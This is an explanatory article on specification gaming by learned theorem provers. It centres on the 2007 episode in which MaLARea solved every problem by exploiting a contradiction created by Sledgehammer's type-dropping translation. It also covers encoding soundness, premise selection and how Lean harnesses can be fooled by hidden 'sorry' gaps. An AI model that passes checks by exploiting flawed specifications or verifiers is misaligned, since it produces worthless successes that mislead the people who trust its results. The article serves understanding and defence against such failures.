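# Specification gaming by learned theorem provers and the exploitation of flawed formal encodings

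## Learned provers, formal encodings and why one contradiction proves everything

A learned theorem prover is a program that searches for mathematical proofs and uses the proofs it has already found to decide what to try next. In 2007 one such system, MaLARea, quickly solved every problem in a set exported from the proof assistant Isabelle, including some thought to be hard. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (Urban and Vyskočil, 2012) attributes this to a flaw in the encoding, the translation of the problems into the prover's formal language. A deliberate simplification had introduced a contradiction into the axioms.

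The episode is an early case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving what its designers intended. A system can do this without intending to. Understanding why requires some knowledge of provers, the libraries they use, and the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement.

### Automated provers

An automated theorem prover searches without human help for a proof of a goal from a set of axioms. Most provers work by refutation. They negate the goal, add the negation to the axioms and look for a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are "every multiple of four is even" and "12 is a multiple of four", and the goal is "12 is even". The prover adds "12 is not even", then derives "12 is even" from the two axioms, which contradicts the negated goal. The axioms and the negated goal therefore cannot all be true,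 so whenever the axioms are true, the goal is too.

*Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) explains that most provers treat the negated goal as just another axiom. The logic does not require the contradiction to involve the negated goal.

A model of a set of axioms is an interpretation of their symbols that makes every axiom true, and a goal follows from the axioms if it is true in every model of them. A prover is *sound* if every goal it proves follows from the axioms. It is *complete* if, given unlimited time, it would prove every goal that follows. Neither property depends on whether the axioms are true of the subject they are meant to describe.

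Completeness also has limited practical value, because a prover has to choose which lemmas to use, which inference to make next and what to substitute for each variable, and the combinations multiply so fast that most hard problems stay out of reach. In *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024) identify these choices as the place where machine learning can help, and they note that the choices usually affect a prover's speed but not its correctness. So a learned guide, the part of a prover that learns from earlier proofs which axioms or steps to try, cannot make a sound prover unsound. It can only steer the search towards proofs that the axioms already allow, so any worthless proof it finds was available before training.

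### Proof assistants and their kernels

With a proof assistant, by contrast, a person writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, usually with a lot of help from the software, and the assistant checks every step. Isabelle, Lean and Mizar are examples. Large programs like these have bugs, so the designers of Isabelle and Lean confined the final check to a small part called the kernel. Bugs in the rest of the program should then not cause it to accept an invalid proof.

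Edinburgh LCF, which dates from the decade after 1975, introduced one way of enforcing this. Its programming language had a type for theorems, and only the kernel could produce values of that type, by applying inference rules to axioms or existing theorems (Paulson, 2025, *50 years of proof assistants*). Another way is the de Bruijn criterion, under which the assistant stores the whole low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it later (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). In Lean, whatever procedure finds a proof must give the kernel a complete proof object. According to the Lean manual, bugs in proof-search procedures therefore do not threaten Lean's soundness.

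### Translating between the two

Formal proofs are laborious to write, and much of the work is in small steps that an automated prover can do alone. Tools that connect a proof assistant to outside provers are called hammers, after Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) still ranks as the most successful. Several other assistants, including Mizar and Rocq, now have one too. A hammer picks facts from the library that look relevant to the user's goal and translates them and the goal into the prover's language. If the prover finds a proof, the hammer rebuilds it inside the assistant so that the kernel can check it, a step called reconstruction.

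Translation is necessary because the two kinds of program use different logics. Isabelle's logic lets a formula quantify over functions and gives every expression a type, such as "list of integers". The provers mostly use first-order logic, with simple types or none. In first-order logic a variable F cannot take the place of a function's name, so F(0) is illegal. The translator therefore invents a symbol, app, and writes app(F, 0) instead. This symbol is a harmless artefact of the encoding and corresponds to nothing in the original problem.

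Types cause more trouble. Blanchette and colleagues recall that the traditional ways of writing them into the formulas added so much text that the provers slowed almost to a stop, so it was tempting to omit some of the type information. An encoding is sound if everything provable after translation was provable before it, and an encoding that omits types can be unsound.

When someone works interactively in Isabelle, reconstruction limits the damage because the kernel will not accept a proof that depends on a fault in the encoding. Some tools skip reconstruction and treat the prover as an oracle, so their users must trust both the prover and the translation.

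### Choosing premises from a large library

By 2012 the Mizar library held more than 50,000 proved theorems and 10,000 definitions, and no prover of the time could do much with all of them at once. Blanchette and colleagues report a 2010 experiment on 1,000 randomly chosen Mizar problems, each supplied with everything proved earlier in the library, on average 40,898 formulas. The prover E, given 30 seconds per problem, solved 21. It solved 153 when a strict filter first selected only the facts linked to the goal through their symbols. In other experiments, provers given roughly the facts that the human author had used proved 40 to 50 per cent of library theorems.

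Premise selection means choosing the few axioms and theorems worth giving to the prover for a particular problem. The simplest method scores a fact highly if most of its symbols already occur in the goal. It fails when a useful fact shares few symbols with the goal. In *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL*, Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues give an example from the verification of cryptographic protocols, a goal with a straightforward proof from four lemmas. Isabelle's symbol-based filter ranked one of the four 3742nd, too low to be passed to any prover, so Sledgehammer failed. Their learned selector, MaSh, ranked all four in its top 35.

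The learner gets its advantage from old proofs. Each theorem in the library becomes a training example that pairs the symbols in its statement with the names of the facts used in its proof. For example, one Mizar theorem states that every relation equals its intersection with the product of its domain and range. Its training example lists the symbols for relation, intersection, product, domain, range and equality, followed by the theorem's own name and the names of two earlier theorems cited in the proof. When a later goal contains those symbols, the learner ranks those names higher.

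MaSh does this, in one of its two algorithms, with little more than counting. For each fact φ it keeps t(φ), the number of known proofs that use φ, and for each feature f (a symbol, say, or a type) it keeps s(φ, f), the number of times φ has served in a proof of something with feature f. The main part of a fact's score for a new goal is

30 · ln t(φ) + Σ w(f) · ln(5 · s(φ, f) / t(φ)),

where the sum runs over the features that link the goal to φ or to theorems proved with its help, and the weight w(f) is larger for rarer features. Two further terms lower the score for features that do not match. The constants 30 and 5 come from trial and error.

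The score depends on φ's appearances in successful proofs and on what those proofs were about, not on what φ means or whether it is true. The first term does not depend on the goal, so a fact that appears in more proofs of any kind ranks higher for every goal, other things being equal.

Newer systems use neural networks instead of counts. *Lean Copilot* (2024) selects premises using numerical representations trained to estimate how relevant a fact is to a goal, and systems such as GPT-f and DeepSeek-Prover generate proof steps. These systems also learn from successful proofs.

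Running a prover on the premises a learned selector chooses is a fairer test than comparing them with the human author's choices, because under that comparison a selector that found a better route than the author's would count as having failed. Urban and Vyskočil had evidence that the two tests differ in practice. In a 2005 experiment, learned selection led to proofs of 2,408 out of 12,529 Mizar theorems, and 329 of those proofs used fewer premises than the originals. A manual inspection found no spurious proofs.

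However, they cautioned that a proof counts as a success for the learner only if the translation was correct. In the first such trial, in 2003, the researchers had translated parts of the Mizar language quickly and partly incorrectly, and some of the successes, though apparently not many, were due to the translation. An unexpectedly short proof can be a discovery or a sign of a faulty translation, and a program that checks only whether a proof exists will treat both the same way.

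### From one contradiction to everything

A set of axioms is *inconsistent* if some statement and its negation both follow from it. In classical logic, a contradiction proves every statement, so a contradiction in a library's theory of matrices makes the library unusable for number theory too. This rule is called explosion, and its derivation is short. Let A be the statement that follows along with its negation, and let B be any statement.

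1. A follows from the axioms.
2. Not-A follows from the axioms.
3. Therefore "A or B", from line 1, because an "or" statement is true as soon as one side of it is.
4. Therefore B, from lines 2 and 3, because one of the two sides holds and line 2 excludes A.

B had no connection with A. It could be a famous open problem, its negation, or 2 = 5. In the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, one line of code declares a false statement as an axiom and a second line uses it to prove that 2 equals 5. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and the chapter warns users to take care.

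Such axioms can look reasonable. The same chapter gives the example of a principle, sound in some programming languages, that a function defined for lists of every type must treat all types alike. Classical logic permits a function that violates this principle by checking whether the list's elements are natural numbers and returning an empty list if they are. Adding the principle to Lean as an axiom therefore produces a contradiction.

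A refutation prover does not need lines 3 and 4. Suppose we add a false axiom, "no multiple of four is even", to the earlier axioms about multiples of four, and the goal is "7 is a multiple of 3". The prover adds the negated goal, "7 is not a multiple of 3", derives "12 is even" and "12 is not even", and stops, reporting success. It never uses the negated goal, because the axioms alone are contradictory, and so is any set that contains them. The same few steps will prove any other goal, provided the prover receives the contradictory axioms.

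A prover can prove any goal from contradictory axioms without making a mistake. Such axioms have no models, so there is no counterexample, and the goal counts as true in all of their models. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, the standard vocabulary in which provers report results, has a status called Theorem for goals that are true in every model of the axioms and another, ContradictoryAxioms, for axioms with no models. A problem with contradictory axioms meets both definitions, so if a prover reports only Theorem, the user won't learn of the contradiction from that report.

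In practice, a prover may never combine the contradictory axioms, because they may be only three formulas in forty thousand and premise selection may not give it all three.

### Four places for a flaw

A learned prover counts as successful when software reports a proof. A flaw in any of four places can make that report worthless.

1. The axioms. They may be false, or inconsistent with one another, because somebody wrote them badly or because the encoding changed them on the way to the prover. Better software does not help: an inconsistent set of axioms, as Naskrecki, in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, puts it to students, proves too much no matter how elegant the program. Even very careful projects have to assume something here. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which accompanies an operating system core verified in Isabelle, names the consistency of higher-order logic as one of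 its assumptions.

2. The statement. The axioms and the proof may be in perfect order while the formal theorem differs from the informal claim that it was supposed to express. The manual of Lean keeps the question whether a theorem has a valid proof apart from the question of what the theorem means. No kernel can answer the latter. Somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

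3. The checker. A bug in the kernel can let an invalid proof through. Running a second checker, written independently, protects against this unless both programs have the bug.

4. The harness, the software around the checker that submits proofs and records success or failure. In Lean a user can fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which proves anything. The editor still puts its marks of approval beside a theorem when the gap is in some lemma on which the theorem depends, so a harness that relied on those marks would record a success. A list of the axioms behind the theorem exposes the gap.

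The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from a source that might be trying to mislead, a category in which it includes unreviewed proofs written by AI. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it again outside that environment, and compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the theorem requested. This removes many opportunities to cheat, but the user must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers do not share a bug, that comparator and its isolated environment work properly, and that the trusted copy states the right theorem.

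## The 2007 experiment in which a learning system exploited dropped types

In 2007, Urban ran MaLARea, a learning system, on problems from an early version of Sledgehammer. It solved all of them, and Lawrence Paulson, one of Sledgehammer's designers, traced this success to a simplification of Isabelle's types that had made the problems inconsistent. The experiment never had its own paper, but Paulson described it in a few sentences in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2010), and Urban and Vyskočil gave it a paragraph in 2012. According to Paulson, MaLARea found the inconsistency in one proof and then easily found it in all the others. Urban and Vyskočil add that it did so even in problems where an ordinary prover's search would have missed the inconsistency.

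The two accounts, one from the learner's side and one from a designer of the translation, agree on what happened and why. Neither gives the number of problems, names the contradictory facts, identifies which of Sledgehammer's several translations was at fault, or states how many of the problems MaLARea could have solved without the contradiction. In the same year, Meng and Paulson (2007) tested translations on 153 Isabelle problems in *Translating Higher-Order Clauses to First-Order Clauses*, but neither account states that these were the problems MaLARea solved.

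### How MaLARea learned from its own proofs

Urban described the first version of MaLARea in a workshop volume, *Empirically Successful Automated Reasoning in Large Theories* (Sutcliffe, Urban and Schulz, 2007). The system runs other provers, at first E and SPASS, on a batch of related problems, each with a goal and a list of available axioms. It chooses which axioms a prover gets and how long the prover may run. Urban assumed that an axiom has the same name in every problem of the batch and that a symbol always means the same thing, because otherwise experience with one problem would be useless for the next.

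The procedure runs as follows.

1. Try every problem with all its axioms and a time limit of 64 seconds. MaLARea has no proofs to learn from yet, so these attempts owe nothing to earlier successes.
2. Try again for one second, with at most 128 axioms, chosen because they share symbols with the goal.
3. Train a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each symbol in a goal as a separate piece of evidence, on every proof found so far, and let it rank the axioms for every unsolved goal.
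4. Run the provers on each unsolved problem with only the top of its ranking, a slice of between 4 and 128 axioms.
5. If any problem falls, go back to step 3 and reset the limits to 4 axioms and one second. If none does, double the number of axioms. After 128 axioms have failed, multiply the time limit by four and start again from 8 axioms.
6. Stop when every problem has a proof, when 128 axioms and 64 seconds yield nothing new, or after 1,000 rounds.

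Urban called this policy "learning-greedy" because MaLARea always chooses a quick attempt with fresh advice over a long attempt without it. He tested it on 252 topology problems from the Mizar library. With five minutes per problem, E solved 89 and SPASS 81, and at least one of them solved 104. MaLARea solved 142 in the same total time of 21 hours. One success could lead to several more. In one run, a proof that needed 128 axioms and a four-second limit led to two more with 64 axioms and a one-second limit, and then to another with 16 axioms.

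MaLARea can easily learn to exploit an inconsistency in the axioms. When a prover derives a contradiction from the axioms alone, it reports a theorem, and MaLARea stores the names of the contradictory facts with the symbols of whatever goal the prover was working on. The program as Urban described it does not check whether the proof used the goal. Urban had also used it only on problems whose goals he assumed to be provable, so success on a hard problem gave no reason to suspect an error. After the next round of training, the contradictory facts rank higher for goals with similar symbols, and once they all fit into a small slice, a prover may need very little time to combine them. Unlike an ordinary lemma, which helps with only some goals, these facts suffice to prove any goal, and each success improves their ranking.

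*Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, 2014) describes MaLARea's choices as a case of exploration versus exploitation, the tradeoff between trying options that might work better and reusing what has worked best so far. Reusing what had worked was enough for MaLARea to take advantage of the flaw in the types, and it had no representation of a flaw or of cheating.

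In the same paragraphs, Urban and Vyskočil describe an opposite case, in which an encoding made learning harder. They ran a version of MaLARea on problems in clausal form, which replaces each "there exists" with an invented symbol. The invented symbols differed from problem to problem, so similar formulas no longer looked similar to the learner. In its first ten rounds on a set of 2,078 Mizar problems, this version solved about 700 instead of about 800. They treat both cases as evidence that the choice of representation affects the learner as well as the prover, and they warn that an inconsistent representation can be fatal.

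### What happens when types disappear

*Encoding Monomorphic and Polymorphic Types* (Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, 2016) defines an encoding as sound if every set of formulas that has a model still has one after translation, and as complete if every set that has a model after translation had one before. For a refutation prover, this means that a sound encoding introduces no new contradictions and a complete encoding preserves all existing ones.

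The simplest encoding, full type erasure, deletes every type. Blanchette and colleagues prove that it is complete, so whatever was provable stays provable, but it is not sound. Their standard example uses one harmless fact from Isabelle's library. The type *unit* has a single element, and the library states that every x of type *unit* equals that element. Erasure removes the words "of type *unit*", leaving the statement that everything equals that element, from which a contradiction follows in four steps.

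1. 0 =, because everything equals.
2. 1 =, for the same reason.
3. Therefore 0 = 1.
4. But the library also contains 0 ≠ 1.

With the types in place, the proof fails at the first step because 0 is a number and the fact about *unit* does not apply to it.

This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a reconstruction of what MaLARea found. Meng and Paulson knew that facts about *unit* caused trouble, so they excluded those with variables of that type from Sledgehammer's translations. Unless the problems given to MaLARea predate this precaution, the contradiction came from somewhere else.

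Many other library facts could also lead to contradictions once their types were dropped. Meng and Paulson give the example of a type with exactly two elements, a and b. The library includes the fact that every x of this type is either a or b. Without the type, this fact implies that the universe has at most two objects, which is false because 0, 1 and 2 are distinct. Any finite type can cause the same problem. Meng and Paulson therefore filtered out facts that express finiteness, but Blanchette and colleagues object that this filter loses some legitimate proofs and still doesn't prevent all unsound reasoning about the sizes of types.

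Erasing types can also merge different meanings of one symbol. For example, every natural number other than 0 is greater than 0. The integers use the same symbols, so without types the statement also covers −1, which is less than 0. In Isabelle, ≤ can also denote the subset relation, so a prover working without types could apply a lemma about the order of the integers to a pair of sets.

Higher-order functions also cause trouble. Sledgehammer replaces anonymous functions with combinators, a few standard functions from which all others can be built. Types restrict how these can be combined. Meng and Paulson point out that without types, the combinator axioms allow a prover to construct a formula that equals its own negation.

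### Why Sledgehammer kept an unsound translation

Paulson recalls that colleagues "expressed horror" at the idea of deliberately using an unsound translation. Sound translations existed, but they were bulky. In the fully typed translation, which Joe Hurd had devised for another proof assistant, a symbol *ti* pairs every term, including each variable, with its type. A function's type already lists the types of its arguments and result, so this repeats information. If a function takes n arguments of type τ and returns a τ, its application contains (n² + 5n + 2)/2 occurrences of τ, which is 8 for two arguments and 13 for three.

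Meng and Paulson's smaller, constant-typed translation attaches type information only to symbols that can have more than one type. The symbol ≤, for instance, is labelled to show whether it compares numbers or sets, which prevents confusion between the two. Variables carry no types. Neither do a and b, the elements of the two-element type, because they can have only one type. The prover therefore receives "x is a or b" without any type information, which makes the translation unsound. A partially typed translation, which adds the function's type wherever a function is applied to an argument, is also unsound.

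Shortened versions of the fully typed and constant-typed translations drop the symbol *app*, which applies a function to an argument, wherever a problem does not need it. The table shows how each translation writes "X ≤ Y" for natural numbers, the length in words of one median-sized problem, and the number of unsound proofs Meng and Paulson found in their tests.

| Translation | "X ≤ Y" after translation | Words | Unsound proofs |
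|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-typed, shortened | `le(X, Y, nat)` | 3,909 | 0 |
| Constant-typed | `app(app(le(nat), X), Y)` | 3,909 | 2 |
| Partially typed | `app(app(le, X, nat⇒nat⇒bool), Y, nat⇒bool)` | 9,188 | 1 |
| Fully typed, shortened | `le(ti(X, nat), ti(Y, nat))` | 5,886 | 0 |
| Fully typed | `ti(app(ti(app(ti(le, nat⇒nat⇒bool), ti(X, nat)), nat⇒bool), ti(Y, nat)), bool)` | 12,317 | 0 |

Meng and Paulson tested the provers E, SPASS and Vampire on 153 problems from Isabelle, most of them with higher-order features, and measured the percentage solved at time limits from 20 to 300 seconds. The shortened constant-typed translation did best with all three provers, and the unshortened fully typed translation did worst. SPASS was the most sensitive to the choice of translation. In an earlier experiment on 79 problems, the partially typed translation sometimes came first, but the later set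 was larger and harder, and by then Meng and Paulson had improved the way they generated the problems.

Comparing sound and unsound translations by their success rates would be unfair if bad proofs counted as successes. Meng and Paulson therefore took the axioms used in each proof, translated them again with full types, and asked a prover to solve the new problem. Vampire alone confirmed at least 94 per cent of the proofs in every trial, and they settled the rest with other provers and some manual work. Every proof that lacked a properly typed counterpart made no use of the goal. The same test would probably have shown that MaLARea's successes were unsound.

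Reconstruction protected ordinary users of Sledgehammer, but it took several attempts to get right. The designers first planned to replay each of the outside prover's inferences inside Isabelle, but the provers left out so much detail that this worked for only a handful of proofs. They then turned to Metis, a smaller prover by Hurd whose proofs Isabelle's kernel can check. At first Metis re-proved the outside prover's steps one by one. In a later, simpler method, Sledgehammer keeps only the names of the lemmas used in the outside proof and has Metis search for its own proof from them. The user receives a single line of Isabelle text. About five per cent of problems were too hard for Metis even with this help.

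If the outside proof depended on a type error, Metis finds no proof from those lemmas unless a legitimate one happens to exist. But even a rejected proof can be a loss to the user, because a prover that has found a contradiction stops and may miss a sound proof that it would have found later. Paulson wrote that sound translations would eliminate this kind of failure but that the overall success rate would "decrease considerably", which he judged the greater loss. The unsound translation remained in use for some time. A developer's note in Isabelle's source code refers to an encoding called const_args as "the unsound default" and describes an even lighter one as "hopefully almost as sound".

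Hurd had gone further and left out all types on the first attempt. If reconstruction failed, his program called the prover again with full types. This suited his users, who chose a few theorems by hand for each problem. Sledgehammer sent hundreds of lemmas chosen by a program, many of them with overloaded symbols. Meng and Paulson expected that removing every type from these lemmas would produce many absurd proofs.

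Sledgehammer also had an unintended protection. According to Paulson, it worked only because its symbol-based relevance filter generally picked too few lemmas to make an inconsistent set. Meng and Paulson's figures support this explanation. None of their translations led to more than two unsound proofs on 153 problems, whereas all of MaLARea's proofs relied on the inconsistency. The comparison is loose because the problems may not have been the same, but Paulson's explanation accounts for the wide gap.

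Paulson called the filter "memoryless" and saw this as a weakness. It kept no record of how often a lemma had appeared in a proof, so it could not learn from success, or learn to assemble a contradiction. Experienced users noticed that unsound proofs tended to mention the same few lemmas, and Paulson suggested removing these, possibly using machine learning. MaLARea also tracked which lemmas appeared in proofs, but it used the information to promote them. Isabelle could have corrected this by rejecting the unsound proofs, but neither account suggests that the results of any such check reached MaLARea, which learned from the output of E and SPASS.

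Paulson concluded that a filter based on machine learning "will fail" as long as Sledgehammer used unsound translations. A better filter would have to be part of Sledgehammer itself, unless somebody invented a translation that was both compact and sound.

### Dropping types without creating contradictions

The solution came from working out which types a translation can safely omit. Claessen, Lillieström and Smallbone had the main idea, and Blanchette, Smallbone and colleagues extended it to the kind of types that Isabelle uses. They call a type *monotonic* if one can add elements to it without making the problem inconsistent. The type *unit* is not monotonic, because a second element would contradict the fact that all its elements are equal.

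Monotonicity matters because an untyped prover works with a single domain that contains every object. If a problem has a model with types of different sizes, and all the types are monotonic, we can enlarge the smaller ones until all have the same size. We can then match up their elements so that one domain serves for all of them. The untyped problem therefore has a model too, so dropping the types introduces no contradiction.

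Blanchette and colleagues illustrate this with a village of monkeys in which each monkey owns at least two bananas and no two monkeys share one. Adding bananas does not break these rules, so the type of bananas is monotonic. Adding monkeys may break them, because five bananas are enough for only two monkeys. In the formal version, the rule against sharing is that if M₁ and M₂ own the same banana, then M₁ = M₂. An equation with a bare variable on one side can limit the size of that variable's type, and a program can look for such equations. It finds one for monkeys and none for bananas. The translation then adds the condition "if M is a monkey" to the formulas about monkeys and omits all type information about bananas.

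The same test handles the earlier example. The fact about *unit* equates a bare variable with (), so the program flags the type as suspicious and rewrites the fact as "if x is a unit, then x = ()". This extra condition removes the contradiction, because a prover would now have to show that 0 is a unit to derive 0 = (), and no axiom allows that. The commutative law x + y = y + x has no bare variable on either side, so it gives no reason to protect the type of numbers.

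No algorithm can decide in every case whether a type is monotonic, so a practical test has to be cautious and will keep some types that the translation could safely omit. This happens with the monkey village, whose axioms still have a model after all types are erased. In that model, infinitely many objects serve as both monkeys and bananas, and each has two bananas of its own. Under a more general notion of monotonicity, the translation can omit every type in the village.

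Isabelle's polymorphic facts, which hold for every type at once, were a harder problem. One states that the first element of the list made by putting X in front of Xs is X. This equation has a bare variable, X, that can have any type, so the test makes every type suspicious and the translation would have to add conditions everywhere. Blanchette and colleagues avoid this by adding conditions only in the formulas that made a type suspicious. They leave formulas that mention the same type without such an equation unchanged. In the monkey village, only the rule against sharing then needs a condition.

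They implemented the new encodings in Sledgehammer and tested them on goals from existing Isabelle work, with E, SPASS, Vampire, Alt-Ergo and Z3. They report that the new encodings were "vastly superior to previous schemes". They also proved the encodings sound and complete, and used Isabelle to check the part of the proof that covers simple types without polymorphism. They had to correct the 2013 conference version, where faulty side conditions in the definitions of two encodings made those encodings incomplete. An incomplete encoding can lose legitimate proofs, but unlike the 2007 simplification, it does not introduce a contradiction for a learner to find.

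Sledgehammer's learned selector, MaSh, appeared the same year as that conference paper, three years after Paulson warned against combining machine learning with unsound translations.

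## What separates a harmless simplification from an exploitable inconsistency

Every translation into a prover's language simplifies something, and most simplifications are harmless. Whether a simplification causes trouble depends partly on what can be proved from the translated axioms and partly on what happens to the proofs afterwards.

### Soundness and how to test for it

Let T be a set of axioms, φ a statement and E an encoding. E is sound for T if E(T) proves E(φ) only when T proves φ. It is complete if E(T) proves E(φ) whenever T proves φ.

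Nobody can check a translation one statement at a time, because there are infinitely many statements. Blanchette and colleagues instead require that any set of formulas with a model still have one after translation. For a refutation prover, meeting this requirement is enough to rule out false theorems.

1. Suppose T does not prove φ.
2. Then some model makes every axiom in T true and φ false, so T together with not-φ has a model.
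3. If E passes the test, the translation of T together with not-φ also has a model.
4. No contradiction follows from formulas that have a model, so a correct prover will never report φ as a theorem.

We can show that an encoding introduces no inconsistency by describing how to turn any model of the original formulas into a model of their translation. For example, one encoding rewrites the fact about Isabelle's one-element type as "if x is a unit, then x = ()". Given a model of the original, we let "is a unit" be true of the type's single element. We can then add any number of new elements to the type and let "is a unit" be false of all of them. The rewritten fact stays true because it applies only to units, so the type can be made large enough to share a domain with the numbers.

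The same simplification can be sound for one class of problems and unsound for another. Bouillaguet and others proved that erasing all types is sound in Jahob, a system for verifying programs. Meng and Paulson point out that Jahob's formulas refer only to integers and Java objects, and the proof assumes that all types have the same size. That assumption fails in Isabelle, whose library contains types of size one and two.

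### Unsound without being inconsistent

An unsound encoding can let a prover derive some false statements without letting it derive all of them. Suppose the prover receives one axiom, the earlier fact that every natural number other than 0 is greater than 0, with its types erased. It is then asked to prove that every *integer* other than 0 is greater than 0. This is false, but erasing its types makes it identical to the axiom, so the prover succeeds immediately. The encoding is therefore unsound. But the erased axiom is consistent, because the natural numbers are a model of it. In that model 0 is not greater than 0, so no prover can derive "0 > 0" from the axiom.

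The erased axiom produces a contradiction when combined with two facts about integers, that −1 differs from 0 and that −1 is not greater than 0. Both facts are true and correctly translated, but the contradiction lets the prover prove "0 > 0" and everything else. So the same unsound encoding may give a consistent problem when the prover receives few facts and an inconsistent one when it receives more.

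The distinction also affects detection. In Meng and Paulson's tests, every proof that failed the check with full types ignored the goal, which is a sign of contradictory axioms. The false proof about integers does use its goal, so someone who looked only for proofs that ignore the goal, or who tested the axioms for consistency, would miss it.

### Simplifications that lose theorems

Simplifications fall into four kinds. The first makes some theorems unprovable, and the second adds a convention without introducing a contradiction. The other two are unsound, and they differ in whether anything checks the resulting proofs before they count as successes.

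The first version of MPTP (2003), Urban's translation of the Mizar library into first-order logic, made some theorems unprovable. To cover the whole library quickly, Urban took shortcuts, such as exporting some rare constructs incompletely. Each problem came with the theorems and definitions that the human author had cited, plus the background facts that Mizar uses implicitly, so every goal should have followed from its axioms. Urban and Vyskočil report that 625 of 27,449 problems, about 2.3 per cent, were instead *counter-satisfiable*, meaning that the prover SPASS found a model in which the axioms were true and the goal was false. Mizar had accepted these theorems, so the translation had dropped or distorted something that their proofs needed. The true number of such problems was probably higher, since SPASS had little time to look for models.

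If a simplification only makes a theorem unprovable, the prover has nothing to exploit. The flaw lowers the success rate because the prover wastes time on a goal it cannot reach, and the learner receives no training example. Examining a model of the axioms in which the goal fails helps locate the flaw.

A model of this kind reveals only losses, though, and not goals that became provable through a mistake in translation. This version of MPTP produced some of those as well. Urban and Vyskočil therefore treat its headline result, that provers proved 41 per cent of the theorems, as uncertain. They also worried that errors in a few translated terms could spread much further once experiments replaced lemmas with their proofs. For the second version, which Urban began in 2005, they report no counter-satisfiable problems among 12,529, although these excluded articles that rely on Mizar's internal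 evaluation of arithmetic, which the translation could not yet handle.

An encoding that loses some theorems can even help a prover solve more problems. Many of Isabelle's facts hold for every type, and Sledgehammer often replaces such a fact with copies for particular types. By default, it makes at most three rounds of copies and adds at most 200 formulas, so it loses any proof that needs a copy it did not make. In tests on 1,000 problems with about 500 facts each, Vampire solved 405 with the copies and 349 with a complete version of the same encoding, while E solved 390 and 355, respectively. The copies made the formulas simpler, which gained more proofs than the missing copies lost.

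### Conventions that add no contradiction

In Lean, 2/0 equals 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions: the square root of −1 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Lean's designers prefer functions that return a value for every input, so where mathematics supplies no value, the library assigns one, which is an artefact of the encoding.

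In Lean, 1/0 = 0, but multiplying both sides by 0 does not prove that 1 = 0. That proof would need the law (x/y)·y = x, which in Lean, as in ordinary mathematics, requires y to be different from 0. Without the law, the multiplication yields only 0 = 0.

The model test shows that no argument, however clever, can derive a contradiction from defining x/0 as 0. In any model of the real numbers, we can define a function that returns the ordinary quotient x/y when y is not 0, and 0 when y is 0. Interpreting division as this function makes every model of the old axioms a model of the new ones. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, gives the stronger conclusion that the definition is *conservative*, meaning that any theorem that does not mention division, but whose proof uses it, was already provable without it. At worst, he writes, the operator is a well-defined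 function other than the usual division.

The convention is safe because it is a definition, and any further law must be proved from it. Many laws then hold without conditions, including (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, where both sides are 0 if z is 0. The law x/x = 1 still requires x to be nonzero, because 0/0 is 0. Adding "x/x = 1 for every x" as an axiom would make the library inconsistent, because 0/0 would equal both 0 and 1.

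Laws without conditions save work for people and provers. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Sébastien Gouëzel notes that the formula for changing variables in an integral needs no check that the function is integrable, because if it isn't, both sides equal 0 by convention. In *618*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Rob writes that setting the inverse of 0 to 0 is also the easiest way to keep the theory of the real numbers with division decidable, so that a program can settle any statement in it.

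The alternatives are cumbersome. Division could take a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not 0. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) challenges anyone who likes this idea to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) this way, which requires proofs that 3, 5 and (2/3) + (4/5) are all nonzero. Paulson also discusses free logics, which allow direct reasoning about whether a value is defined. But in these logics even x = x fails when x is undefined, and they have not been widely adopted.

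Sometimes no convenient value is available. Paulson considers "the natural number less than 0", which in Isabelle denotes some natural number, although nobody can prove which. All impossible descriptions of a natural number denote the same one, so it is a theorem that the natural number less than 0 equals both the smallest even prime greater than 2 and the smallest exponent that is a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A prover may use these equations, but they help only with goals about things that do not exist.

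The remaining danger is that users may state theorems incorrectly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, advises in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020) that "/" should be read as a different function that agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division has a value. Even though this definition is consistent, a statement that fails to exclude zero may become easier, harder or false under the convention.

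### The same unsound translation, checked and unchecked

Early Sledgehammer and the 2007 experiment are examples of the other two kinds. Sledgehammer's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted", according to the abstract of *Three years of experience with Sledgehammer*. Isabelle's kernel checked that output, whereas MaLARea counted the prover's successes without such a check.

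Although the unsound translation was tolerable, Blanchette and colleagues recall that unsound proofs caused a large share of reconstruction failures and often concealed sound proofs, since a prover stops at the first contradiction it finds. In 2010 Paulson still thought that giving up the translation would do more harm than keeping it. In *Sledgehammer* (2022), he called it the "single greatest flaw" of the original tool. By then, compact sound translations had appeared, so users no longer had to choose between compactness and soundness.

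### A sound encoding that hindered the learner

An encoding can be logically correct and still be bad for learning. For example, MaLARea solved about 100 fewer Mizar problems with a clausal form that replaces "for every x there is a y greater than x" with "for every x, sk(x) is greater than x", where the invented symbol sk, called a Skolem function, picks a suitable y. The new formulas have a model exactly when the old ones do, so this step is sound and complete. The harm came only from the names of the invented symbols, which don't affect the logic.

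Part of the loss came from a second source of training data, which MaLARea draws from its failures. When Mace or Paradox finds a small model that shows why a goal does not follow, MaLARea evaluates every available formula in that model and records which are true. Formulas that are true in the same models probably have something in common, and using this information often improves the choice of axioms. But if the same function is called sk3 in one problem and sk17 in another, a model that interprets sk3 does not interpret sk17, so the system could not evaluate many of the clauses. Urban and Vyskočil see a trade-off, because clauses are smaller than whole formulas and let the learner choose more precisely.

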